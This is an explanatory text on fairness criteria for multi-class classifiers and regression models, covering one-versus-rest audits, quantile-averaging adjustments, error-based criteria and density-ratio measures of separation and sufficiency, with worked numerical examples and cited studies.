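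Suppose one ten-class system has a 20-point gap in a single error rate and another has 20-point gaps in thirty of them. The largest gap is the same for both. An average distinguishes them, but it shrinks the first system's gap to about 0.2 points by spreading it over 90 error rates. That could hide a serious problem, such as emergencies being labelled routine more often for one group. As a compromise, researchers who use the biographies often report the root mean square of the 28 gaps, which gives large gaps more weight than a plain average does. Another compromise is Dentcheva and Tian's training method, which minimizes average loss plus a penalty for losses above the average, first across the groups within each class and then across the classes.

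Estimation error also inflates the largest gap. Suppose a perfectly fair system has ten classes, and an auditor estimates each of the 90 gaps with a standard error of 5 points. A single estimated gap would typically be 3 or 4 points, but the largest of the 90 would be about 13 if the estimation errors are roughly independent. With more classes or groups, the largest estimated gap would be higher still, even though the system is just as fair.

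Dentcheva and Tian therefore object to reporting these numbers without any measure of uncertainty. They propose a standard statistical test, Pearson's chi-square test, for each true class. It compares the counts in each group with the counts expected if predictions didn't depend on the group. In the triage table, the expected counts are 10 urgent and 10 routine labels per group. The statistic is 10, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.7% of the time. With three classes to test, Dentcheva and Tian divide the usual 5% threshold by three, which gives about 1.7%, so the software fails the test even though it satisfies equal recall.

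But they declare a classifier fair if no test finds a difference, and that rewards small samples. If the hospital had seen only 20 emergency patients from each group, with the same proportions, chance alone would produce such a difference 37% of the time, and the same software would pass. (The test is also unreliable with counts that small.)

Scarce data also cause problems during training. In experiments with the COMPAS data, *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports that models looked fairer on their training data than on new data, especially when training examples were few. With some fairness methods, this gap was twice as large as with ordinary training. Those experiments used yes-or-no predictions, and with more classes the same data would provide fewer examples per class.

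### One class against the rest

A common way to avoid multi-class measures, called one-versus-rest, is to pick one class, merge all the others, and use a yes-or-no measure. Grazioso and colleagues ran a large comparison of how much this approach distorts the results and concluded that it is an unreliable basis for audits.

They used two datasets. One describes students who dropped out (32%), were still enrolled (18%) or graduated (50%). The other is Adult, a US census dataset that normally has two classes, income above or below $50,000. To get a third class, they split the low earners by education, although no institution sorts people this way. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, and tested them by ten-fold cross-validation, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth. They gave each forest a "native" score, the largest gap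 over all classes and pairs of groups, and then scored the same predictions one class against the rest. They also trained separate yes-or-no forests for each class. All scores are averages over the ten folds.

These are the results for sex in the Adult data, using the multi-class forest's predictions throughout:

| Measure | Low income, less education, against the rest | Low income, more education, against the rest | High income against the rest | Native score |
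|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.049 | 0.323 | 0.274 | 0.323 |
| Predictive parity | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| Equalized odds | 0.091 | 0.334 | 0.178 | 0.334 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.125 | 0.037 |

For demographic parity, the native score in each fold is by definition the largest of the one-versus-rest scores. An auditor who checks every class, as New York City's audit rule for hiring tools requires, therefore recovers the native score and also learns which class it came from. Grazioso and colleagues treat the difference between 0.049 and 0.323 as a severe underestimate, which it would be for an auditor who looked only at the first class. The scores 0.049 and 0.274 add up to 0.323 because a group that is over-represented in one class must be under-represented in the others by the same total.

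The same holds for predictive parity, and for demographic parity among people who share some legitimate characteristic. The 0.065 in the predictive parity row is consistent with this, even though it is higher than any of the three class scores, because the scores are averaged over ten folds. If the worst class changes from fold to fold, the average of the largest scores from each fold exceeds the average for any one class.

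A one-versus-rest check of equalized odds can miss a violation of separation or report one that isn't there, even if it covers every class. For each class, it merges everyone outside the class and computes a single false positive rate for them. If group b's emergency patients are labeled "routine" more often than group a's, and its urgent patients less often, the two differences can cancel. The merged rate can also differ between groups when every separate error rate is equal, because the mix of classes among the merged people may differ.

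Equal accuracy fails in a different way. One-versus-rest counts a dropout mislabelled as a graduate as an error for both the dropout and graduate classes, but not for the enrolled class. Every mistake counts twice, so the overall error rate is half the sum of the one-versus-rest error rates. When the gaps between groups have opposite signs for different classes, they partly cancel in the total. That probably happened in the Adult data. If the high-income gap of 0.125 has the opposite sign to the other two, half the sum of the three gaps is about 0.036, close to the native score of 0.037. Grazioso and colleagues describe the 0.125 as an overestimate, but it is just as reasonable to say that overall accuracy hid a real difference in how well the forest recognised high earners among women and men.

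The separately trained yes-or-no forests support a narrower conclusion, that auditing a three-class system by building a two-class one can mislead, because the two systems make different errors. For students grouped by gender and international status, the forest that separated enrolled students from the rest had an accuracy gap of 0.40, compared with a native score of 0.24. It found only 42% of the enrolled students because it had learned mostly from the large merged class.

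Some of the largest native scores come from very small groups. International men make up 0.68% of the student data, or about 30 people, so each test fold has about three of them spread over three true classes. When Grazioso and colleagues balanced the training data with synthetic examples, the native equalized odds score for these intersecting groups rose from 0.61 to 0.90. With so few people in a cell, one prediction can move a rate from 0 to 1, and the native measure uses the most extreme cell. The score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence about how the model would treat international men in general.

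### How independence and separation can both hold

For yes-or-no decisions, independence and separation conflict whenever base rates differ and the predictions are of any use. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more classes they can hold together, though only under special conditions. Here is an example:

| True class | Share of group a | Share of group b | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 |
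|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Within each true class, the prediction rates are the same for both groups, so separation holds. Independence holds too, because in each group 31% of people get prediction 1, 31% get prediction 2 and 38% get prediction 3. The predictions are informative, since they distinguish class 3 from the others fairly well. But they don't distinguish class 1 from class 2 at all, and the groups differ only in their shares of those two classes.

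To see the general rule, collect the prediction rates in a matrix $M$ with one column per true class, and write a group's class shares as a vector $\mathbf{p}_a$. If separation holds, every group has the same $M$, and its selection rates are $M\mathbf{p}_a$. Independence then requires

$$M(\mathbf{p}_a - \mathbf{p}_b) = \mathbf{0}.$$

With three or more classes, $M$ can cancel some differences and preserve others. Under Grazioso and colleagues' theorem, the rank of $M$ must be at least 2 and at most $K-1$, and $M$ must map every difference between a group's class shares and the population's to zero.

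They consider this extremely unlikely to happen by accident, because the class shares come from the population while $M$ changes with the model and even with the random seed. Training for both criteria could make it happen, and Boubekraoui and colleagues offer that option, with a tolerance for small violations. One way for a classifier to satisfy both is to stop making the distinctions on which the groups differ.

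In the example, people in group b have good reason to complain, because a prediction of class 1 is right 73% of the time in group a and 15% of the time in group b. Sufficiency fails badly. Grazioso and colleagues show that separation and sufficiency can't both hold if base rates differ and at least one prediction sometimes goes to people of every true class. Because the example satisfies separation, it has to violate sufficiency. A one-versus-rest audit would wrongly report a violation of equalized odds, because 17% of group a and 29% of group b get prediction 1 among people outside class 1.

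### The most accurate classifier under a criterion

Much recent theory is about how accurate a classifier can be once somebody has chosen a fairness criterion. In 2022, Alghamdi and colleagues compared ten earlier methods for making classifiers fairer. Only two clearly handled more than two classes, and a third could in principle but had not been tested on multi-class problems. Their own method multiplies a trained model's class probabilities by correction factors, and they tested it on data from more than a million Brazilian school exams.

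Zhang and colleagues derive the form of the most accurate classifier for independence, equal recall or full separation, allowing a chosen amount of violation. It needn't know anyone's group. For independence, it gives each class $i$ the score

$$\beta_i(x) = \eta_i(x) + \sum_a \lambda_{i,a}\left(1 - \frac{p_a(x)}{\omega_a}\right)$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. Here $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that someone with features $x$ belongs to class $i$, $p_a(x)$ is the probability that they belong to group a, and $\omega_a$ is that group's share of the population. The numbers $\lambda_{i,a}$ set the size of the corrections. If a person's features reveal nothing about their group, every bracket is zero and the classifier simply picks the most probable class. If the features suggest group a more than average, the bracket for that group is negative, and a positive $\lambda_{i,a}$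 makes class $i$ less likely. Someone whose class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 could thus get the second class after a small correction. For ten classes and two groups, independence has 20 such corrections and full separation has 200.

The best classifier may have to choose at random when scores tie. Putzel and Lee's method relies more on randomness, because it changes a trained model's predictions with certain probabilities. They warn that always taking the most probable class can bring back the original, unfair predictions. They also found that the optimizer sometimes met the criterion by never predicting one of the classes. In simulations with three classes, this happened in 30% of runs when the goal was accuracy, and in 0.2% when rare combinations of group and class counted as much as common ones.

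These methods can reduce disparities with only a modest loss of predictive performance. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared theirs with ordinary logistic regression on seven multi-class datasets. In 90.5% of their comparisons, at least one version offered a better combination of fairness and predictive performance. Performance suffered on the two datasets with the most classes. The benchmarks are a little odd, because they list a "positive" outcome for each dataset, such as long-term use of contraception, although their method needs no favourable class, and in one dataset the sensitive attribute is the type of a wine.

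None of this work establishes which criterion to use. Zhang and colleagues' classifier is optimal only for the criterion it is given. The usual candidates are selection rates, recall and error rates, which are linear functions of each group's confusion matrix and so keep the optimization manageable. The reliability of a prediction is not linear, because its denominator, the number of people who get that prediction, changes with the classifier. Sufficiency is missing from the main criteria in all four papers. The three-class example above satisfies independence, equal recall, full separation and equal overall accuracy (59% in both groups), so a method that enforces any of these would have no fairness reason to change it. Of the conditions Putzel and Lee propose, only the classwise one rules it out, because group a's wrong predictions fall mostly in class 2 and group b's mostly in class 1.

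## Regression: what should be equal when the output is a number

Regression means predicting a number, such as a salary, a year's medical costs or the amount a person can afford to repay. Numbers are ordered, like the lender's credit tiers, but they have no fixed number of steps. With four tiers, there were three cutoffs for checking whether a borrower got a given tier or a better one. With loan amounts, any amount can be a cutoff, such as at least $5,000 or at least $5,001, and a group can be ahead at some cutoffs and behind at others.

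### Independence at every threshold

Independence requires the share of each group at or above a threshold $z$ to match, whatever the threshold:

$$P(\hat{Y}\ge z \mid A=a)=P(\hat{Y}\ge z\mid A=b)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

A numeric prediction has to satisfy infinitely many such equations, while a yes-or-no decision has to satisfy only one. The stricter condition is useful because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, applying any cut-off to predictions that meet it produces decisions that satisfy demographic parity. A company that sells a tool for scoring job candidates might want that guarantee, since it can't know what cut-off each employer will use.

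But the condition also constrains things that nobody may have complained about. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, consider salary recommendations that are lower on average for some groups. Someone who objects to that may not mind if the recommendations are also more varied in one group, yet independence forces the spread, the tails and the shape of the distributions to match as well. They propose requiring only equal means:

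$$E[\hat{Y}\mid A=a]=E[\hat{Y}\mid A=b].$$

They measure a violation by the variance of the mean prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. This also works when the attribute is a number, such as age, because a second model can learn how the mean prediction changes with the attribute.

When the predicted number is an amount of money paid to people, equal group means give each group a share of the total in proportion to its size, which is close to the moral idea behind demographic parity. If the number is a score to be compared with a cut-off, groups with equal means can still pass at very different rates.

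### Same mean, same median, different chances

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, constructed a family of examples that makes this clear. In one of them, two groups of job candidates have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in group a and 14 in group b. The medians are also 50. The share of each group that passes depends on the cut-off as follows:

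| Cut-off | Group a passing | Group b passing | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |
| 70 | 0.04% | 7.7% | 0.006 |

An employer who screens out only the weakest candidates favours group a, while one who interviews only candidates above 70 overwhelmingly favours group b. Which group the scores favour therefore depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. New York City's rule for hiring tools that give scores compares groups at the median, which is the one cut-off where these two groups tie.

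The problem also occurs in real data. Filippi and colleagues analyzed scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and passed everyone above 50 out of 100. They checked each model for gender and for ethnicity, which gave 20 cases. In four cases, the model met the four-fifths rule at either the company's cut-off or the median, but not at both, and in three of those four the violation appeared only at the company's cut-off. They suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible selection rates, or reporting the share of selection rates at which it is at least 0.8. Both measures are useful if the cut-off is unknown, but if it is known, checking the impact ratio there is simpler and more relevant.

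Another option is to report the largest gap between the groups' pass rates at any threshold, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It is zero exactly when independence holds. In the example it is about 19 percentage points, and it occurs at thresholds near 41 and 59. The largest gap can understate disparities among the few people at the top. At a threshold of 70, the gap is under 8 points, but a candidate from group b is about 180 times as likely to pass.

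The largest gap also ignores how far apart the predictions are. If a lender offers $10,000 to everyone in group a and $9,999 to everyone in group b, the largest gap is 100 percentage points, because all of group a and none of group b gets at least $10,000. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by matching people who have the same rank in their own groups and, in its simplest version, averaging the differences between their predictions. It is $1 for the two loan offers and 6.4 points for the job candidates. However, it depends on the scale, so the ranking of two systems can change when predictions are measured in the logarithm of dollars instead of dollars. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods based on this distance can be sensitive to outliers.

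### Equal errors or capped errors

None of these conditions uses the true outcome, so a bank could satisfy independence by giving everyone a random loan amount. Error-based criteria compare predictions with true outcomes, and the simplest requires the average size of the errors to be equal across groups. *FairMT* (2025), a framework for training one model on several tasks, lists this as "error parity" and notes that fair regression "lacks a universally adopted metric".

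Agarwal and colleagues object that requiring equal errors can make a model worse for everybody. Suppose a model predicts incomes with an average error of $4,000 in group a and $7,000 in group b, where incomes are less regular. If no model can get below $7,000 for group b, the only way to equalize the errors is to raise group a's average error to $7,000, which doesn't help anyone in group b.

They propose bounded group loss, a cap on the average error of every group:

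$$E[\ell(Y,\hat{Y})\mid A=a]\le \zeta\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

$\ell$ is the designer's chosen measure of error, such as the absolute or squared difference, and $\zeta$ is the cap. The income model meets a cap of $8,000 but not one of $6,000. Agarwal and colleagues would take that failure as a reason to collect more data on group b or to find more informative features for its members. A designer can also lower the cap as far as possible, which amounts to minimizing the error of the worst-served group.

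A cap on each group's average error still permits large inequalities below it. Under a cap of $8,000, one group's average error could be $1,000 and another's $7,900. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and a group whose incomes are inherently unpredictable may exceed it however much data the designer collects. Agarwal and colleagues prove that their training method works for bounded group loss, but their experiments cover only independence.

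*FairMT* takes an intermediate approach. It penalizes only groups whose errors exceed the best achievable level, so making predictions worse for the best-served group does not reduce the penalty. The paper also argues that shrinking the gaps in error brings the groups' predictions closer together. That can't be true in general, because perfect predictions have no error in any group but still differ between groups as much as the true outcomes do.

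### The direction of an error

Squaring an error, or taking its absolute value, discards its sign. Define the error as the prediction minus the true outcome, and suppose there are two people in each group:

| | Errors | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | +10 and −10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Group b | −10 and −10 | 100 | 10 | −10 |

The groups satisfy equal average error, and any cap that one meets the other meets too. Yet the model underestimates everyone in group b.

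An underestimate can help or harm group b, depending on how the prediction is used. If an insurer bases prices on predicted claims, an underestimate means a cheaper policy. If a lender bases loan sizes on how much it predicts people can repay, an underestimate means a smaller loan than the borrower could have managed. The error is calculated the same way in both cases, so an auditor has to know how the organisation uses the prediction before interpreting the error's sign.

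Health economists have used signed errors for years because of how some countries pay health insurers. Under a system called risk adjustment, a regulator predicts each member's medical spending and pays the insurer that amount. If the formula underestimates spending for people with a certain illness, an insurer loses money on them and has a reason to give them poor service or keep them away. *Limitations of P-Values and R^2 for Stepwise Regression Building* (2018) describes two measures. The predictive ratio, common in the United States, is a group's predicted spending divided by its actual spending. Net compensation, more common in Europe, is the group's average signed error, calculated as predicted minus actual spending.

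The ratio of predicted to actual costs and net compensation, the difference between them, can give different answers about which group is worse off. If a group costs $12,000 per person and the formula predicts $9,000, the ratio is 0.75 and net compensation is −$3,000. If another group costs $2,000 per person and the formula predicts $1,400, the ratio is lower, at 0.7, but the insurer loses only $600 per person. The loss per person seems to be a better guide to an insurer's incentives, at least if its other costs per member are similar.

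*Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019) defines fairness through such group-level errors on the grounds that many underpaid groups have much higher average costs. Independence would be a bad criterion here because it would require the same distribution of payments for people with and without a chronic illness, and the payment system is meant to pay more for people who cost more.

To compare groups directly, *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) subtracts the average signed error of one group, $g$, from that of a reference group, $r$:

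$$U = \bar{e}_r-\bar{e}_g.$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is a group's average signed error. With group a as the reference, the table above gives $U = 0-(-10) = 10$. The method adds $U$ to the training objective with a separate weight for each group. As written, this term isn't squared and has no floor at zero, so it keeps falling as predictions for group $g$ rise, even after the two averages match. The weight therefore determines whether the correction falls short of equality or overshoots it.

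Getting each group's average signed error to zero is often easy. An ordinary least-squares regression that includes an indicator for each group does so automatically on its training data. Meeting this condition alone may not mean much, because large positive and negative errors within a group can cancel.

### Calibration for numbers

Calibration by group rules out some of that cancelling. del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, define it only for scores of yes-or-no outcomes, where the share of positive outcomes has to match the score. The natural version for numbers replaces the share with an average:

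$$E[Y\mid \hat{Y}=v, A=a]=v\quad\text{for every value } v \text{ and group } a.$$

Calibration requires that people predicted to have $5,000 of medical spending cost $5,000 on average in each group. A formula can fail this test even if a group's average signed error is zero. Suppose it predicts $3,000 for the group's healthier half, who cost $2,000, and $7,000 for the sicker half, who cost $8,000. An insurer paid the predicted amounts makes $1,000 on each healthier member and loses $1,000 on each sicker one.

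For yes-or-no outcomes, the average determines the whole distribution, so equal averages at every score are enough for sufficiency. Calibration is weaker than sufficiency when the outcome is a number, because groups with the same average at a given score can still have different distributions. Among people predicted to cost $5,000, everyone in one group might cost about $5,000, while in another group one person in ten costs $50,000 and the rest cost nothing. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, but the second group is riskier for a small insurer. Calibration also allows quite uninformative predictions, since predicting the group's average for each member satisfies it.

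The criteria can conflict in regression, as they do in yes-or-no decisions. If predictions are calibrated within each group, averaging both sides of the calibration equation over a group shows that its mean prediction equals its mean outcome. Calibrated predictions can therefore have equal means across groups only if the groups have equal mean outcomes. Independence is stricter than equal means, so calibrated predictions can satisfy it only under the same condition.

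### Making predictions independent of the group

Someone who does want independence can get it by adjusting the predictions of an existing model. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, worked out the adjustment that adds the least squared error. It uses each group's quantile function, which gives the prediction found at any chosen rank in the group, such as the median or the 90th percentile. The steps are:

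1. Train an ordinary model and collect its predictions for each group.
2. For a new person, find the rank of her prediction within her own group.
3. Look up the prediction at that rank in every group.
4. Average those predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

In symbols, if $f(x,a)$ is the original prediction, $F_a$ converts a prediction into a rank within group a, $Q_{a'}$ is the quantile function of group $a'$ and $p_{a'}$ is that group's population share, the new prediction is

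$$g(x,a)=\sum_{a'}p_{a'}\,Q_{a'}\big(F_a(f(x,a))\big).$$

Suppose the two groups of job candidates in the earlier example are the same size. A candidate from group a who scores 62 is two standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 97.7% of her group. The candidate at the same rank in group b scores 78. Both now get 70, the average of their two scores. Adjusting every score this way leaves both group means at 50 and gives both groups a standard deviation of 10, so about 2.3% of each group scores above 70. The order within each group stays the same, but the top half of group a gains points and its bottom half loses them, while the reverse happens in group b.

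Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the method with salaries. Suppose 60 workers belong to group a and 40 to group b, and the predicted market salary is $10,000 higher in group a at every rank, with medians of $50,000 and $40,000. The worker at the median of either group then gets $46,000. They note that paying one worker from each group this way can cost extra, here $92,000 instead of $90,000. But total payroll stays the same, because 60 workers lose $4,000 each and 40 gain $6,000 each.

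The moral assumption is that people with the same rank in their own groups deserve the same prediction. That is plausible if the salary gap comes from discrimination in the market. It is much less plausible for medical costs, where applying it would move money away from people with expensive illnesses.

The method needs to know each person's group, both to set up the adjustment and to apply it. It needs true outcomes only in the first step, so an organisation can set up the adjustment using people whose outcomes it doesn't know. It works on top of any model, but only approximately in finite samples. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected largest gap between two groups is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of people from the smaller group used for the adjustment. This bound is about 19 percentage points for 1,000 people and 6 for 10,000, though the gaps in their experiments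 are usually smaller.

Quantile averaging is the best solution for squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) considers the same problem for more general measures of prediction error.

### What independence costs

Independence makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable if the groups' true outcomes differ. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved that under independence, the average absolute errors of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their mean outcomes. Both groups have the same mean prediction, $m$. Each group's average absolute error is at least the distance from $m$ to its mean outcome, and these two distances add up to at least the distance between the mean outcomes. If mean incomes are $50,000 and $40,000, the errors add up to at least $10,000, even if incomes could otherwise be predicted perfectly. The bound still holds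 if independence is relaxed to equal mean predictions, because the argument uses only that property of independence.

The loss of accuracy may not be spread evenly across groups. Zhao warns that a minority can lose accuracy with little change in the overall figures. If one group is 5% of the population and its average error rises by the whole $10,000 while everyone else's stays the same, the overall average error rises by only $500.

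Quantile averaging also changes predictions more for the smaller group. If the groups' predictions differ by $d$ at some rank, the prediction for a person at that rank moves by $p_b d$ in group a and by $p_a d$ in group b. With a 90–10 split, predictions for the minority move nine times as far as those for the majority. Squaring these movements and weighting them by group size gives an added squared error of $p_a p_b$ times the average of $d^2$ over all ranks. For the job candidates, $p_a p_b$ is 1/4 and the average of $d^2$ is 64, so the added error is 16.

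Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. These are their results with random forests, where the gap is the largest difference between the groups at any threshold:

| Data and outcome | Squared error before | Squared error after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities, violent crime rate | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| US law students, grades | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
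| US youth survey, grades | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils, final grade | 3.59 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Students at one university, grades | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squared error rose by between 14% and 65%. The rise was largest on the crime data, where most of it was inevitable. The two groups there are communities with larger and smaller shares of black residents. They are almost equal in number, and their mean crime rates are 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so equalizing the means alone should add about a quarter of $0.22^2$, or 0.012, to the squared error. The actual increase was 0.013. For the law students, the 39% increase looks too large for such a small initial gap. Part of it probably comes from estimation error, or from how Chzhen and colleagues chose model settings, which accepted up to 10% more error for a smaller gap.

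These increases in error are also only as meaningful as the recorded outcomes. In the salary example, error is the distance from a market salary that may itself be discriminatory, and the adjustment is meant to move away from that salary.

### Settling for partial parity

Removing half the gap between groups adds only a quarter as much squared error as removing all of it, because the added error is proportional to the square of the gap removed. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) builds on this by letting the designer set a maximum Wasserstein distance between any two groups. When the distance is the root mean square of the gaps at each rank, the best solution for two groups shrinks every gap by the same factor. Other versions of the distance either remove small gaps and reduce the rest by a fixed amount, or leave small gaps alone and cut large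 ones down to the limit. In simulations where the groups differed across most ranks, halving the allowed distance removed almost half the gap and added about a quarter as much error as removing all of it, as the formula predicts.

Halving the distance can still leave large disparities in the tails. For the job candidates, it would change the standard deviations from 6 and 14 to 8 and 12. The shares above 70 would be 0.6% and 4.8%, so group b would still be almost eight times as likely to pass.

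Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 adults in California, using census survey data from 2018. The model used education, occupation, working hours and six other features, but not race. Before adjustment, predictions for white and non-white adults at the same rank differed by an average of 0.19 on the log scale, or roughly 20% of income. Aiming for full parity reduced this gap on new data by more than 90% and lowered the share of variation in income that the model explained from 58.2% to 57.4%. When the allowed distance was about half the original, the model avoided around 60% of that loss in accuracy.

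This loss is much smaller than in the crime data, mainly because the gap between the groups was small compared with the variation in incomes. The estimate comes from a single split of the data, and Wang and colleagues caution that converting predictions to ranks and back causes some of the measured loss.

When they divided the sample into white, black and Asian adults, the largest gap was between black and Asian adults however strict the limit was. An auditor who compared each group only with the white majority would have missed it. Full parity was also harder to achieve with three groups, and the largest gap fell by 71%.

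Another way to limit the downsides of parity is to require it only where the predictions matter. Charpentier and colleagues let the designer pick a few thresholds and require equal shares of each group below them. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require matching distributions only above one threshold, with the same share of each group reaching it. Their example is a hospital that gives intensive monitoring to patients with a high predicted risk. In the simplest case, their method averages the groups' quantile functions above the threshold. Below it, the method leaves predictions unchanged, except that it lowers any that would otherwise cross the threshold.

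This makes sense if the hospital treats everyone below the threshold alike. If it later uses the lower scores, for example to decide who gets a follow-up call, the guarantee doesn't cover that decision. Charpentier and colleagues call the choice of thresholds normative and warn that a poor choice can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution. They recommend publishing the thresholds and testing how the results change with different ones.

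## Regression: measuring separation and sufficiency

Separation is hard to check when the true outcome is an exact income or medical bill, because there may be nobody with the same outcome to compare a person with. Sufficiency has the same problem because it compares people with the same prediction. Independence and the error-based criteria avoid this problem because they compare whole groups.

### Bins can reverse the verdict

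An obvious remedy is to sort the outcomes into bins and treat everyone in a bin as alike. Suppose two models predict the incomes of four people, in thousands of dollars:

| Person | True income | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, Ann | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Group a, Adam | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Group b, Beth | 34 | 30 | 34 |
| Group b, Bill | 38 | 34 | 38 |

Model Y is perfect, and model X underestimates everyone in group b by $4,000. If an auditor puts all four people in one bin from 30 to 40, model X seems to satisfy separation because both groups get predictions of 30 and 34, while model Y seems to violate it because group b's predictions are higher. Bins of 30–32, 33–35 and 36–38 reverse these results. Only the middle bin contains people from both groups, Adam and Beth, and model X gives them different predictions while model Y gives them the same one. But the narrow bins leave the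 other two people out of the comparison.

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, object that someone has to choose the bin boundaries. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, object similarly to dividing a numeric sensitive attribute, such as age, into brackets. Narrow brackets contain too few people for reliable statistics, and wide ones hide differences between the people in them.

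### Guessing the group from the prediction

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, proposed measures that need no bins. If separation holds, then once you know someone's true outcome, the prediction tells you nothing more about their group. For two groups, numbered 0 and 1, an auditor can test this as follows:

1. Collect each person's group, true outcome $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$.
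2. Train an "outcome-only" classifier that estimates the probability of each group from $y$.
3. Train a "full" classifier that estimates it from both $y$ and $\hat{y}$.
4. Compare the two probabilities for each person, and average the results.

One way to compare them is with a ratio. Separation requires a prediction to be equally common in both groups among people with the same true outcome, so the ratio of its densities in the two groups should be 1. Bayes' rule turns that density ratio into a ratio of odds, which classifiers can estimate. Let $p_i$ be the outcome-only classifier's probability that person $i$ belongs to group 1, and $q_i$ the full classifier's. For $n$ people, the measure is

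$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{q_i/(1-q_i)}{p_i/(1-p_i)}.$$

This measure is the average factor by which knowing the prediction, in addition to the outcome, multiplies the odds that someone belongs to group 1. If the outcome-only classifier gives a person a 50% chance of being in group 1 and the full classifier gives 75%, the odds rise from 1 to 3, so that person's ratio is 3.

The other comparison estimates conditional mutual information, which is how much the prediction reveals about the group when the true outcome is already known:

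$$I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\frac{q_i^{*}}{p_i^{*}}.$$

Here $p_i^{*}$ and $q_i^{*}$ are the probabilities that the outcome-only and full classifiers, respectively, give to person $i$'s actual group. The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio $q_i^{*}/p_i^{*}$, and a result of zero means the prediction didn't help identify the group. The formula also works with more than two groups.

To measure sufficiency, the auditor replaces the outcome-only classifier with one that sees only the prediction. The comparison then shows whether the true outcome helps guess someone's group once the prediction is known.

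A drawback of the ratio is that, unlike mutual information, it depends on how the groups are numbered. Suppose that, among people with the same true outcome, 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 get a high prediction, and the rest get a low one. The ratio is 3 for a high prediction and 0.5 for a low one, and with groups of equal size it averages 1.5. Swapping the group numbers changes the average to 1.33 but leaves the mutual information at 0.086.

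Xu (2026) proves in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* that a small mutual information also limits how strongly any test can link predictions to groups. If the test and the group variable both range from −1 to 1, a mutual information of 0.02 means that their covariance among people with the same true outcome averages at most 0.2. The bound holds for the true mutual information, not for an estimate. An auditor can estimate mutual information by counting when outcomes have only a few possible values, but Xu notes that continuous outcomes often need additional models, like the classifiers above.

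### Different estimators rank models differently

The formulas don't specify which kind of classifier to use, and the choice matters a great deal. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) trained 22 regression models on each of three datasets, to predict the grades of about 20,000 law students, crime in about 2,000 US communities and the medical costs of about 1,300 insured people. They then scored each model's fairness with the averaged ratio, once with each estimator, and checked whether the estimators ranked the models in the same order.

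They started with logistic regression, the classifier used in earlier work, and two variants of it, ridge and lasso, which penalize large weights. They also tried two "kernel" versions, Gaussian and polynomial, which can fit curved patterns. Finally, they tried methods that estimate the density ratio directly without a classifier, such as least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). These are some of the rank correlations with the results from logistic regression, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order:

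| Criterion and estimator | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separation, Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Separation, polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Sufficiency, ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sufficiency, Gaussian kernel | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Sufficiency, polynomial kernel | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Sufficiency, LSIF | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.12 |

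With 22 models, a correlation between about −0.42 and 0.42 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so for many of these pairs there is no evidence that the rankings are related. The individual figures also aren't very stable. For separation with the polynomial kernel on the crime data, Almajed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.07 in the first table and 0.69 in the second.

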